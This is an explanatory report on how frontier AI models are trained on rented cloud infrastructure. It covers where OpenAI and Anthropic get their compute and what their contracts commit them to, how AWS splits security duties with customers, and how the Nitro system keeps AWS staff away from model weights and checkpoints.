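# Cloud platforms as hosts for frontier AI training: security duties and customer checks

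## What a cloud platform rents out and how an AI model is trained on it

In cloud computing, a provider builds data centers, keeps the machines in them running, and rents those machines to customers, who use them over a network. Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, train them on rented computers. This raises the question of who protects a model while it sits on another company's hardware. Governments also increasingly want providers to know who is renting large amounts of computing power and who is actually using it.

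Developers rent mostly because of cost. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) cite the large upfront price of a data center with tens of thousands of AI chips and economies of scale. AI supercomputers have also grown quickly. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, and by 2024 the AI company xAI had one with 200,000. The computing performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months over that period.

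### Infrastructure, platform, software

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the standard definitions of cloud services. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) defines Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) as the supply of "processing, storage, networks, and other fundamental computing resources" on which the customer can run any software, including operating systems. The customer controls the operating system, the storage and the applications, and perhaps a few network settings such as a firewall. The provider controls the physical machines and the software that divides their capacity among customers. A developer that rents servers full of AI chips and installs its own training code on them is buying IaaS.

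In Platform as a Service (PaaS), the provider also runs the operating system, and the customer supplies only its application. Amazon's SageMaker works roughly this way when a customer provides a training script and Amazon sets up the machines to run it. In Software as a Service (SaaS), the customer uses a finished application and controls little beyond some settings. An AI example is sending questions to a ready-made language model hosted by a cloud company. Heim and colleagues leave SaaS out of their proposals for oversight of providers, and include PaaS only where the customer has enough control over what the hardware does. This distinction seems right, because a customer who can only query a finished model cannot use the same machines to train a model of its own design.

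Large AI training fits some of the NIST definition badly. Mell and Grance describe a shared pool that customers can draw on without talking to anyone and that often seems unlimited to them. AI chips don't fit that description. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a small Tamil-language model trained on one rented server, records that even eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips most AI training uses) were scarce at the provider in the week before launch. A cluster that a provider runs for a single developer is closer to what NIST calls a private cloud, which a third party may own and operate off the customer's premises. The definition also has the provider meter what each customer uses, and that part does apply to AI training.

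### Kinds of server and kinds of provider

A rented server may be virtual or physical. With a virtual machine, a program called a hypervisor divides one computer into several that behave like separate ones, so unrelated customers can share the hardware. With a bare-metal server, one customer has the whole machine and installs an operating system directly on it, without a hypervisor. But the provider still owns the machine, has physical access to it, and will rent it to someone else afterwards.

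In colocation, the customer brings its own computers and rents only space, power, cooling and a network connection in another company's building. This hardly counts as IaaS under NIST's definition, because the customer owns the processors, but the building's owner still controls who can enter.

The biggest providers are general clouds, which rent out AI chips alongside ordinary web hosting and databases. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, ranks Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the three largest overall and almost certainly the three largest for AI. Smaller firms called "neoclouds" focus on AI. The largest is CoreWeave, with 850 megawatts of active data center capacity according to Epoch AI, and there are dozens more, such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and resells it, so a customer with a Microsoft contract may be running on machines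 that Microsoft does not own.

Some companies rent some of their computing hardware and own the rest, or are their own cloud provider. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes two training systems, one in IBM's public cloud that several tenants can share and one on IBM's own premises for its largest jobs.

### A training run from booking to export

Training a model means finding good values for its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Whoever copies the weights has the model, so it matters which machines hold them during a training run.

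The customer first books the hardware. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells fixed-term bookings called Capacity Blocks. Each covers one to 64 servers for up to six months, with at most 512 GPUs or 1,024 of Amazon's own Trainium chips. Customers can book up to eight weeks ahead and share a block among several accounts, so the account that books the chips may not be the one that uses them (AWS, 2026). AWS uses "colocation" here to mean only that it places the servers close together on a fast network. A frontier developer needs far more than 512 chips and negotiates its own contract. In both cases, the cluster holds no model weights at this point.

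The developer then copies the training data, which for a language model is mostly text, into storage that the servers can reach, and the servers read it in portions during the run. The Agaram team also took a hash of each data file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and checked the files against their original hashes throughout the run. When the job starts, the training software fills the GPUs' memory with starting values, usually random ones. These values are the model's initial weights, so the weights are on the host's machines from the start of training.

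The long middle of the run repeats one short cycle. Each group of chips processes its own portion of the data and calculates how to change the weights to reduce the model's prediction errors. The groups exchange their results over the network, apply the same change and move on to the next portion. This takes unusual hardware. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs with 141 gigabytes of memory each, two conventional processors, and a separate 400-gigabit-per-second network adapter for each GPU.

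A large model does not fit on one chip. Seventy billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, which would fill an H200 and leave no room for the other numbers that training software has to store. The software splits the weights into pieces, called shards, and spreads them over many chips. A thief who got into one GPU would get only a fragment of the model, but a large cluster usually holds several complete copies, each spread over its own group of servers.

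Because the chips work in step, one broken server can stop the rest. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes such failures on Aurora, a US government supercomputer rather than a cloud. When a server died, the run stopped and the software restarted it with a spare. A server that kept running but produced invalid numbers was worse, because they could spread into the weights and then into the saved copies. The team had each process check its own results for invalid numbers, so that the software could stop the run and replace the server. A cluster's owner knows which machines have failed before. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes training on the developer's own premises. Before a large run, the developer excluded any machine with a record of faults, because such machines tended to fail again even after repair. A cloud tenant has to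 rely on the provider for that fault history.

Since failures are routine, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and whatever else it needs to resume. In the *K2-Horizon* runs, all the processes wrote their shards together. The team deleted older checkpoints to save space but kept a milestone copy about every 5,000 steps. It also uploaded completed checkpoints to Amazon S3, a cloud storage service, in case the cluster's own file system failed. The weights were then in GPU memory, on the cluster's shared storage and in S3, and the last two each held the whole model in one place. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of a run on 504 GPUs, examines the same path from GPU to network storage as a bottleneck. Checkpoints are probably an easier target for theft than weights in GPU memory, because a stored file is complete and stays in place.

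When training ends, the developer exports the final weights and returns the machines. The sequence is easy to follow in the small Agaram run because one rented server did everything. Throughout training, the team's desktop machine fetched the newest checkpoint about every two hours, and the final one arrived at 07:48. The server was set to wait for a signal that the copy was safe and then shut itself down. By 07:51, after about 149 hours, it was gone from the provider's list. The team then had the weights on its own hardware and depended on the provider to clear the disks before the next tenant used them.

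After training a commercial model, developers usually copy its weights to more servers to answer users' questions, rather than just moving them back to their own machines. Many of these servers are also rented. Epoch AI notes that the large clouds all host models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The number of machines holding the weights can therefore increase after training ends.

### Measuring computing power

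An operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of operations it uses. Proposals for checks on large customers often set their thresholds in this unit. The total is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and the run's length in seconds. NVIDIA lists its H100 chip at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip many zeros. Without that shortcut, the speed is half as high, about 989 trillion. If a customer filled the largest Capacity Block with 512 H100s, ran them for 182 days and got 40 percent of the peak speed (an assumption, though not an unusual one), the run would use 512 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 15.7 million seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

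Total processing performance (TPP) describes a single chip, and US export controls use it to decide which chips need a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs those controls, gives the formula in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). TPP is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, not counting any speedup from sparsity, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is one of the thresholds at which the controls begin. The H100's TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800, the same figure that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) uses a higher threshold of 21,000. For chips below that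 threshold that meet a list of further conditions, BIS now reviews applications to export to China case by case instead of starting from a presumption of refusal.

The third unit, the H100-equivalent, makes it possible to add up different makes of chip. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit operations by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A chip at the 4,800 threshold would count as roughly 0.3. Epoch AI put third-quarter 2026 shipments of Google's TPU chips through the chip company Broadcom at 2 million H100-equivalents.

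All of these units measure only arithmetic. A chip that is fast at arithmetic can still spend much of its time waiting for data from memory or from neighboring chips. BIS accounted for this in its 2026 rule by adding a limit on memory bandwidth to the limit on TPP.

### Why the host matters, and what banks have to do with it

Theft of the weights is the most obvious danger. A thief who breaks in gets the product of the whole training run and can run the model without any of the restrictions its developer placed on users. The provider owns most of the places where the weights are held during a hosted run, so its physical security, staff and software matter as much as the developer's own.

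Sabotage has had less attention. The faulty servers on Aurora could have spoiled a model by accident. An intruder who controlled part of a host might spoil one on purpose, with changes harder to spot than invalid numbers. Heim and colleagues also consider attacks on models already in use, which could take down dozens of critical services at once if they all depended on the same model.

When rented capacity is misused, the customer is the threat. Someone who cannot legally buy advanced chips, or would rather not be seen buying them, may be able to rent them instead. The provider sees the bills and some technical data on how heavily the hardware is used, and Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to recognize a large training run. It does not reveal what data the run uses. A division of duties that the industry calls shared responsibility determines how far the provider and the customer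 must each protect against any of this.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking. International standards against money laundering and terrorist financing require banks to verify their customers' identities, keep records and act to stop illicit flows of money, so that a criminal cannot easily open an account under a false name or behind a shell company. Heim and colleagues use these checks as one model for what compute providers could do.

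Export rules already apply this idea. Under the January 2026 policy, a company seeking Bureau of Industry and Security approval to ship such chips to China must show that the recipient will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access (using a chip over a network without possessing it). The applicant must also list any remote users located in, or with a parent company based in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela.

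## Where OpenAI and Anthropic train their models

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud partners own "virtually all" of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI's main hosts in 2026 are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and most of its chips are Nvidia's. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025. In 2026 it added CoreWeave and SpaceX, which now owns xAI and its data centers.

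Few companies have enough computing power to host frontier AI training. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to about 5 million H100s. All five companies except Meta are major cloud providers. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent, though that figure excludes smuggled chips and any machines they rent abroad.

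### How Epoch AI arrives at its numbers

Companies rarely publish chip counts, so Epoch AI estimates them. It calculates total sales of each kind of chip, mostly from chip makers' revenue and average prices, and then divides the total among the buyers. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how that half splits. For 2025, Epoch AI attributes 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft, about 13 percent to Meta and about 9 percent each to Amazon and Google. It assigns all of Google's TPU chips to Google and all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon. Epoch AI had less evidence on Oracle, because only one research firm had estimated its Nvidia purchases, and only for 2024.

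AI companies may use chips that other companies own, so Epoch AI estimates use separately from ownership. Its estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's disclosure that it had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. To convert this power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling at the time, with a delay of up to two quarters between sale and use. A server needs about 1,275 watts per H100 and about 1,833 per GB200, a newer chip that counts as roughly two and a half H100s. The result is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The interval is wide partly because it is unclear whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers only the computers or the whole building, including its cooling. OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives a similar estimate of 1.64 million.

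The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because it starts from a figure of 1.4 gigawatts in a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than the rest of Anthropic's fleet, and gets an average of 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Multiplying this average by 1,377 megawatts, the middle of Epoch AI's range for power, gives 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

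Anthropic's reported spending in 2025 was $6.8 billion, or 42 percent of OpenAI's, which doesn't fit well with the memo's figure of about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Cheaper chips or a large addition of capacity late in the year could explain some of the gap. Two Amazon campuses in Indiana and Mississippi provide better support, as Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had between 500,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium chips there at the end of 2025. Anthropic was also renting from Google, so a total of around a million H100-equivalents is plausible, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate.

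It is also unclear which machines should count toward each company's total. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Anthropic's Claude models to their cloud customers. Anthropic pays for the computing behind those services, so Epoch AI includes it, at roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's total. Microsoft's service running OpenAI's models may be up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet, but Epoch AI leaves it out because OpenAI did not pay for those machines. The weights are on all of these machines regardless of who pays, so the accounting makes no difference for security.

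### Project Rainier

Amazon built the main site of Project Rainier, its cluster for Anthropic, on farmland in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the first land clearing to February 2024 and lists seven buildings in operation by June 2025. By October 2026 there were 18, with 1,037 megawatts of power for the computers and computing capacity equal to 818,000 Nvidia H100s, or about 1.2 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI expects 14 more buildings, with newer Trainium3 chips, to bring the site to the equivalent of about 1.75 million H100s in early 2028.

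Much of this timeline rests on satellite pictures. Epoch AI uses a rule of thumb that a data center opens five months after its roof is complete. For the two newest buildings, it added four months because cooling equipment still looked unfinished, and by that estimate it counts both as operational. The best-supported date is October 2025, when the head of AWS said in an interview that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana.

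Amazon controls nearly every layer of the Project Rainier site. It put up the buildings, designed and owns the chips, and supplies the network. Digital Watch's *Trainium2 power surges as AWS's Project Rainier enters service for Anthropic* describes how fast links called NeuronLinks join four servers so that their 64 chips act as one machine. A second Amazon network, the Elastic Fabric Adapter, connects these groups within and between buildings. Amazon's teams also adjust the power delivery and cooling. Anthropic runs its own training jobs on this infrastructure.

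Anthropic seems to be the only customer using Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana. Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025) reported that all the chips in the first seven buildings were for training and running Claude. Epoch AI is slightly more cautious and presumes that Anthropic is "the sole or predominant user" there. The Mississippi campus probably serves Anthropic too, but that claim comes from an industry analyst, and exclusive use is less certain. When Anthropic announced a larger agreement with Amazon in April 2026, it said it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. Because the same fleet is used for both, Amazon's machines probably hold finished weights as well as those still in training.

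### Abilene

More companies share control of OpenAI's largest site, in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency mining company, developed the site and operates it, according to Cleanview. Lancium owns the land and the electrical infrastructure, according to the industry directory Data Center Observer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips, which are Nvidia B200s and B300s, and OpenAI as their user. Oracle presumably also provides the network that joins the chips, as part of its cloud service. This arrangement is normal for Oracle, which has told investors that the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes on computing equipment because it leases its data centers.

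Cleanview lists OpenAI as the end customer "via Oracle", so OpenAI may have to go through Oracle to ask Crusoe for stricter rules about who may enter the building. At New Carlisle, Anthropic would ask Amazon.

Crusoe switched on the first 200 megawatts in September 2025, using grid power and on-site gas generators. By November 2026, Abilene had 824 megawatts for its computers and about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. It does more computation than New Carlisle with a fifth less power because its chips are more efficient.

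Abilene was the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion program of data centers for OpenAI that had seven US locations in April 2026. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI has pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene. Microsoft has arranged with Crusoe to lease the land for the six unbuilt data centers. OpenAI appears to be the only user of the existing machines, but Microsoft will probably be its neighbor.

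### How a dedicated cluster differs from ordinary rental

New Carlisle has more than a thousand times as many chips as the largest Capacity Block that an AWS customer can book. No provider keeps that much hardware idle for customers who need it at short notice, so a frontier developer has to order capacity before it exists. Global Data Center Hub reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) that Anthropic procures computing 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. The provider then builds for a single tenant that stays for years.

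On an ordinary cloud server, an attacker may rent part of the same machine as another customer and try to break through the hypervisor. Dedicating a whole cluster to one customer mostly removes that danger, but the provider's staff, the building's operator and the contractors who repair the machines could still compromise it. If the cluster shares login and management systems with the rest of the provider's cloud, someone who broke into those systems could also reach the cluster.

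The provider also knows who its customer is. Amazon knew Anthropic's name, owners and purpose years before most of the chips arrived. Identity checks matter more for smaller rentals, where a customer can sign up with a few documents and a payment method, and for capacity sold through a reseller. A very large customer can also negotiate its own security terms instead of accepting the standard division of duties, as small customers normally do.

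### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic's contracts are unusually visible because it plans to sell shares to the public, and US companies must file a registration statement before doing so. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26 and an amendment on November 2. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company's signed commitments total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

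The table shows four of the largest arrangements. The amounts for the three cloud companies come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and are minimums that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. The SpaceX amount is a maximum (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The notice terms for the SpaceX arrangement come from *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

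| Provider | Amount | Period | How the contract can end or shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall and can cancel only for a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel for a breach, or drop capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
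| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

Google is also due to supply more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion on top of its minimum. Smaller providers also have large contracts. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice, so its income could fall while these bills stayed the same.

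A developer this short of capacity cannot easily leave a host whose security it finds inadequate. Anthropic states in its prospectus that its work depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". In the third quarter of 2026, the company spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments. These cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts and were a main reason for its $567 million operating loss. The filing does not name the supplier, but Cape Fear Advisors cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic was the unnamed customer behind $5.03 billion of SpaceX's revenue in the same quarter. The two figures are consistent, though neither company has confirmed the connection.

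Some of the promised capacity may never arrive, because about $213.8 billion of the commitments can be terminated or depends on conditions, such as a provider finding money or buildings. A $34.9 billion part of Anthropic's deal with the neocloud Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on the facility. According to the amended filing, some providers also rely on outside financing to buy chips, and contracted capacity could come late or not at all if lenders lend less.

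Anthropic reduces its dependence on any single host by spreading its work across several providers, using software it built to assign jobs to Trainium, TPU, Nvidia or AMD chips. This helps if one provider raises prices or has an outage. It is less helpful for keeping the weights secret, because there are copies on the machines of every company that runs the model, and a thief could get the weights by stealing any one of them.

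Cloud providers also depend on their customers. CoreWeave's filing for the first quarter of 2026 shows that one customer accounted for 45 percent of its $2 billion revenue and another for 20 percent. Epoch AI considers these almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. By Sean's calculation, the minimum Amazon is due from Anthropic equals about 19 percent of the roughly $578 billion of future business AWS had under contract in September. This much revenue gives a provider good reason to protect the customer's models. It would also make the provider reluctant to cut that customer off, which matters for any policy that relies on cloud companies to police large users.

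### Hosts that are also investors and rivals

Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023 and put in about $8 billion over several rounds. Fortune (2026) reported that a company filing from April valued the stake at roughly $74 billion. Amazon invested another $5 billion that month alongside a new computing agreement, and it may add up to $20 billion more, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Some of Amazon's investment therefore returns to it as rent for computing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes contract exhibits that cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent and let Google tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic, and has been an investor in OpenAI since 2019.

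The same companies compete with the developers they host. Google's Gemini models compete directly with Claude and OpenAI's models, and SpaceX, which hosts Anthropic, owns SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the developer of the Grok models. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in the prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" when chips are short. It also warns that they may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs and use this to compete with it.

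That second warning is plausible even if no host looks at a customer's data. A provider knows long in advance how many chips a customer has ordered, and usage data that can reveal a large training run would be useful to a rival developer. Copying the weights would be much more serious, and a host that has invested in the developer would damage the value of its own shares by doing so. Anthropic's security standard for its model weights addresses insiders at cloud companies, whatever their employer's motives.

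### Developers that own their hardware

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs get most of their computing from their parent companies, Google and Meta. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 DeepMind had 1.58 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million, and Meta's lab had about 1 million. These figures are rougher than the one for OpenAI. Google says that its cloud business used around half of its AI computing in 2025, and DeepMind's models account for part of that half. Meta has never said how it divides its chips between the AI lab and the systems that choose advertisements and posts.

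SpaceXAI has the largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI puts it at 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, ahead of New Carlisle and Abilene. A developer that trains in its own data center does not have to trust another company's cloud staff with its weights, though it still has to protect them from its own staff.

Some companies that own AI chips also rent more from cloud providers or rent out their own. Meta owns roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power but has also signed cloud contracts worth $14.2 billion with CoreWeave and $10 billion with Google. SpaceX rents spare Nvidia chips to Anthropic.

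Anthropic is moving partway toward its own infrastructure. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and has them installed in dedicated facilities that other companies run. The first opened in 2026, and the filing names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services. Forlini puts rent under the program's five-year leases at $125.2 billion before interest. Anthropic still buys little outright. According to Global Data Center Hub, it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Its signed leases still waiting to start at the end of June came to roughly $321.4 billion.

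If the program grows as planned, cloud partners will no longer own virtually all of Anthropic's capacity, as Epoch AI says they do now, although Anthropic itself will own hardly any more of it. At sites without a cloud provider, Anthropic will have to do the security work that Amazon does in Indiana, or pay contractors such as Fluidstack to do it.

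## How Amazon Web Services divides security duties with its customers

Under its standard *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer for security "in" the cloud. AWS protects the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that divides machines among customers, while the customer protects whatever it puts on those machines.

The division of security duties depends on the service. Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), which rents out servers, is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), so the customer has to secure its operating system, applications and firewall settings. With the storage service S3, AWS also runs the operating system and platform, while the customer manages its data, chooses encryption and decides who has access. A training run normally uses both services, so the developer has to keep track of a different set of duties for each.

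AWS calls some duties "shared", which mostly means that AWS and the customer each do the same kind of work separately, and neither has to check the other's. In patching, for example, AWS fixes flaws in its infrastructure and the customer fixes flaws in its own operating system.

### The layers of a training cluster

The table below shows roughly how the model divides duties for a cluster of EC2 servers. The last column marks the layers where both AWS and the customer have duties. The job scheduler is the program that assigns training jobs to servers.

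| Layer | What AWS does | What the customer does | Whose duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Controls entry; supplies power and cooling | Nothing | AWS |
| Hardware and firmware | Installs, repairs and updates the machines | Nothing | AWS |
| Virtualization or bare-metal management | Keeps customers' machines apart and limits staff access | Secures any hypervisor it installs on a bare-metal server | AWS, or both on bare metal |
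| Cluster network | Runs the switches and cables | Sets firewall rules and turns on optional encryption | **Both** |
| Storage | Runs the disks and storage software | Decides who can read and write, and keeps backups | **Both** |
| Operating system and drivers | Offers ready-made versions | Chooses, configures and patches them | Customer |
| Job scheduler | Runs part of it if the customer buys a managed service | Decides who can submit jobs and what they can reach | **Both** if managed, otherwise customer |
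| Accounts and permissions | Runs the login and permission system | Grants and removes access; protects passwords | **Both** |
| Encryption keys | Runs the key service | Chooses the keys and who may use them | **Both** |
| Training code | Nothing | Writes and checks it, including code from outside | Customer |
| Checkpoints and weights | Protects the systems that hold them | Controls access to every copy and deletes old ones | **Both** |
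| Logs | Records its staff's maintenance commands; offers logging tools | Turns on logging for its own systems and reads the results | **Both** |

AWS's shared responsibility model divides duties between AWS and the customer, and leaves out Nvidia. Nvidia writes the drivers for its GPUs and has to fix flaws in them, but the customer has to notice each fix and install it on thousands of servers, probably during a training run.

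A small mistake can do the most damage in the permissions layer. KodeKloud, a training company, describes a case documented by the security firm Sysdig in which an attacker gained full control of a customer's AWS environment in under ten minutes and then tried to start GPU servers to train models. AWS's standard customer agreement makes customers responsible for everything that happens in their accounts, authorized or not, unless AWS caused it by breaching the agreement.

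Some information about a cluster also has less protection than the data inside it. In its Service Terms, AWS excludes labels, access rules and permissions from its definition of customer content and advises customers to put nothing confidential in them. If a developer labels its storage with the name and size of an unreleased model, AWS's promises about customer content therefore don't cover that information.

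### How Nitro limits AWS's own staff

On a conventional virtualized server, the software for storage, networking and management runs on the same main processor as the customers' virtual machines. An administrator who can log in to that software may be able to read customers' data in memory. AWS's Nitro system, launched in 2017, removes most of this software from the main processor and gives staff no way to log in.

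Nitro has three parts. Separate cards with their own processors handle storage, networking and management. A security chip checks the server's firmware when it starts and blocks unauthorized changes. The third part is a small hypervisor. *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (All Things Distributed, 2020) explains that because the cards do everything else, AWS can leave out the hypervisor and rent the whole machine as a bare-metal server. The cards and the chip stay in place, so AWS can still manage the server while the customer uses its processor and memory directly.

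AWS staff doing maintenance can use only a limited set of commands. According to AWS's white paper on Nitro, every command requires authorization, AWS logs each use, and none can read customer data. AWS's *Passive communications design* adds that Nitro components never open outbound connections in normal operation. One hardened service waits for commands, carries them out and returns the results. This should make it harder to send stolen data out unnoticed, because any connection a component opened on its own would be abnormal.

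These protections extend to AI chips. AWSInsider (2024) quotes a company statement that no Amazon employee can reach data that customers send to a GPU or other AI accelerator, including on servers with Trainium chips, which Anthropic uses. AWS has also put the main promise in its contract, the AWS Service Terms, which state that staff have no technical means to read, copy or change content on a Nitro server or on an encrypted disk attached to one.

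### What the independent review covered

AWS hired the British security company NCC Group to review Nitro's design in early 2023. The reviewers concluded that the design supported all seven claims they considered, including that staff cannot log in to the servers, that no maintenance command can reach customer content, and that the servers run only software that AWS has tested and signed. Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* quotes NCC Group's finding of "no gaps in the Nitro System" that would compromise the claims.

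According to the report, Nitro also limits what a dishonest administrator can do. Each administrator receives a short-lived digital token that works only for particular commands and machines, and quotas restrict how many machines one person's misuse could affect. AWS designed the system so that such an attack should do about as much damage as a minor hardware failure.

But NCC Group reviewed the system's design, mostly by interviewing AWS's engineers and reading documents that AWS supplied. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of the report, state that they did no hands-on testing and did not examine in detail how AWS had built the components. They left out the hypervisor, firmware, Nitro cards and physical security of the data centers. They do not guarantee that AWS's information was correct or that the real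 system matches the design.

NCC Group's review is useful evidence because an outside expert could have found a maintenance command that exposed customer memory, and it found none. The review is much weaker evidence about programming errors, or about an insider who could physically tamper with a server. The title *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation* is fair only if readers understand how narrow the review was.

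AWS has since added a component to its hypervisor that controls all access to virtual machines' memory, which Saidi describes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. AWS used formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification in every possible case, to show that virtual machines cannot access each other's private data. The proof covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and assumes that the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) work correctly. AWS introduced the component on servers with its own Graviton5 processors, so a training cluster built on other processors would not benefit from that release. The company plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs.

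In slides from a 2026 conference, AWS calls claims without assurance "veneer security" and lists its own evidence: the NCC Group review, two AWS white papers and the promise in its Service Terms. Customers still have to trust that AWS built Nitro as designed, that its signing process would catch a malicious engineer, and that its guards keep intruders away from the machines. They cannot inspect the machines in person because the AWS terms for EC2 require them to waive any right of physical access. Confidential computing is meant to reduce this dependence by letting customers verify some of the protections themselves.

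### Following one checkpoint

A model with one trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Its checkpoints are several times larger because they also hold data for the optimizer, the part of the training software that updates the weights. For each weight, the widely used Adam optimizer often stores a more precise four-byte copy and two four-byte running averages. That adds 12 terabytes, for a total of about 14.

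A thief would need only the weights, and copying 2 terabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about 27 minutes.

The checkpoint begins in GPU memory, in pieces spread over many chips. AWS's Nitro System is supposed to keep AWS staff and other customers out of that memory. The developer has to keep everyone else out, including its own employees who don't need access, because anyone with full control of the operating system can probably copy the data. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes how to set up servers that even the customer's administrators cannot access, though this is harder on a training cluster that engineers have to repair and adjust every day.

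SageMaker HyperPod is an AWS service that sets up and manages training clusters. In September 2025, AWS added an option to save frequent checkpoints in the servers' main memory so that a run could recover more quickly after a failure (AWS's *Announcing Managed Tiered Checkpointing for Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2025)). Turning it on installs an AWS background program on the cluster to manage that memory, according to AWS's *ClusterTieredStorageConfig*. The developer is responsible for who can use the servers but relies on AWS to write this program safely.

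HyperPod's checkpointing service copies data to adjacent machines in case one fails (AWS's *HyperPod managed tiered checkpointing*). The copies travel over a network that AWS runs, and each server opens several network ports to receive them. AWS restricts access to these ports by default and recommends that customers keep the restrictions. For ordinary SageMaker training jobs, customers can also choose to encrypt traffic between servers (AWS's *Security and compliance*). A developer that decides against encryption because it would slow training too much accepts the risk of unencrypted traffic.

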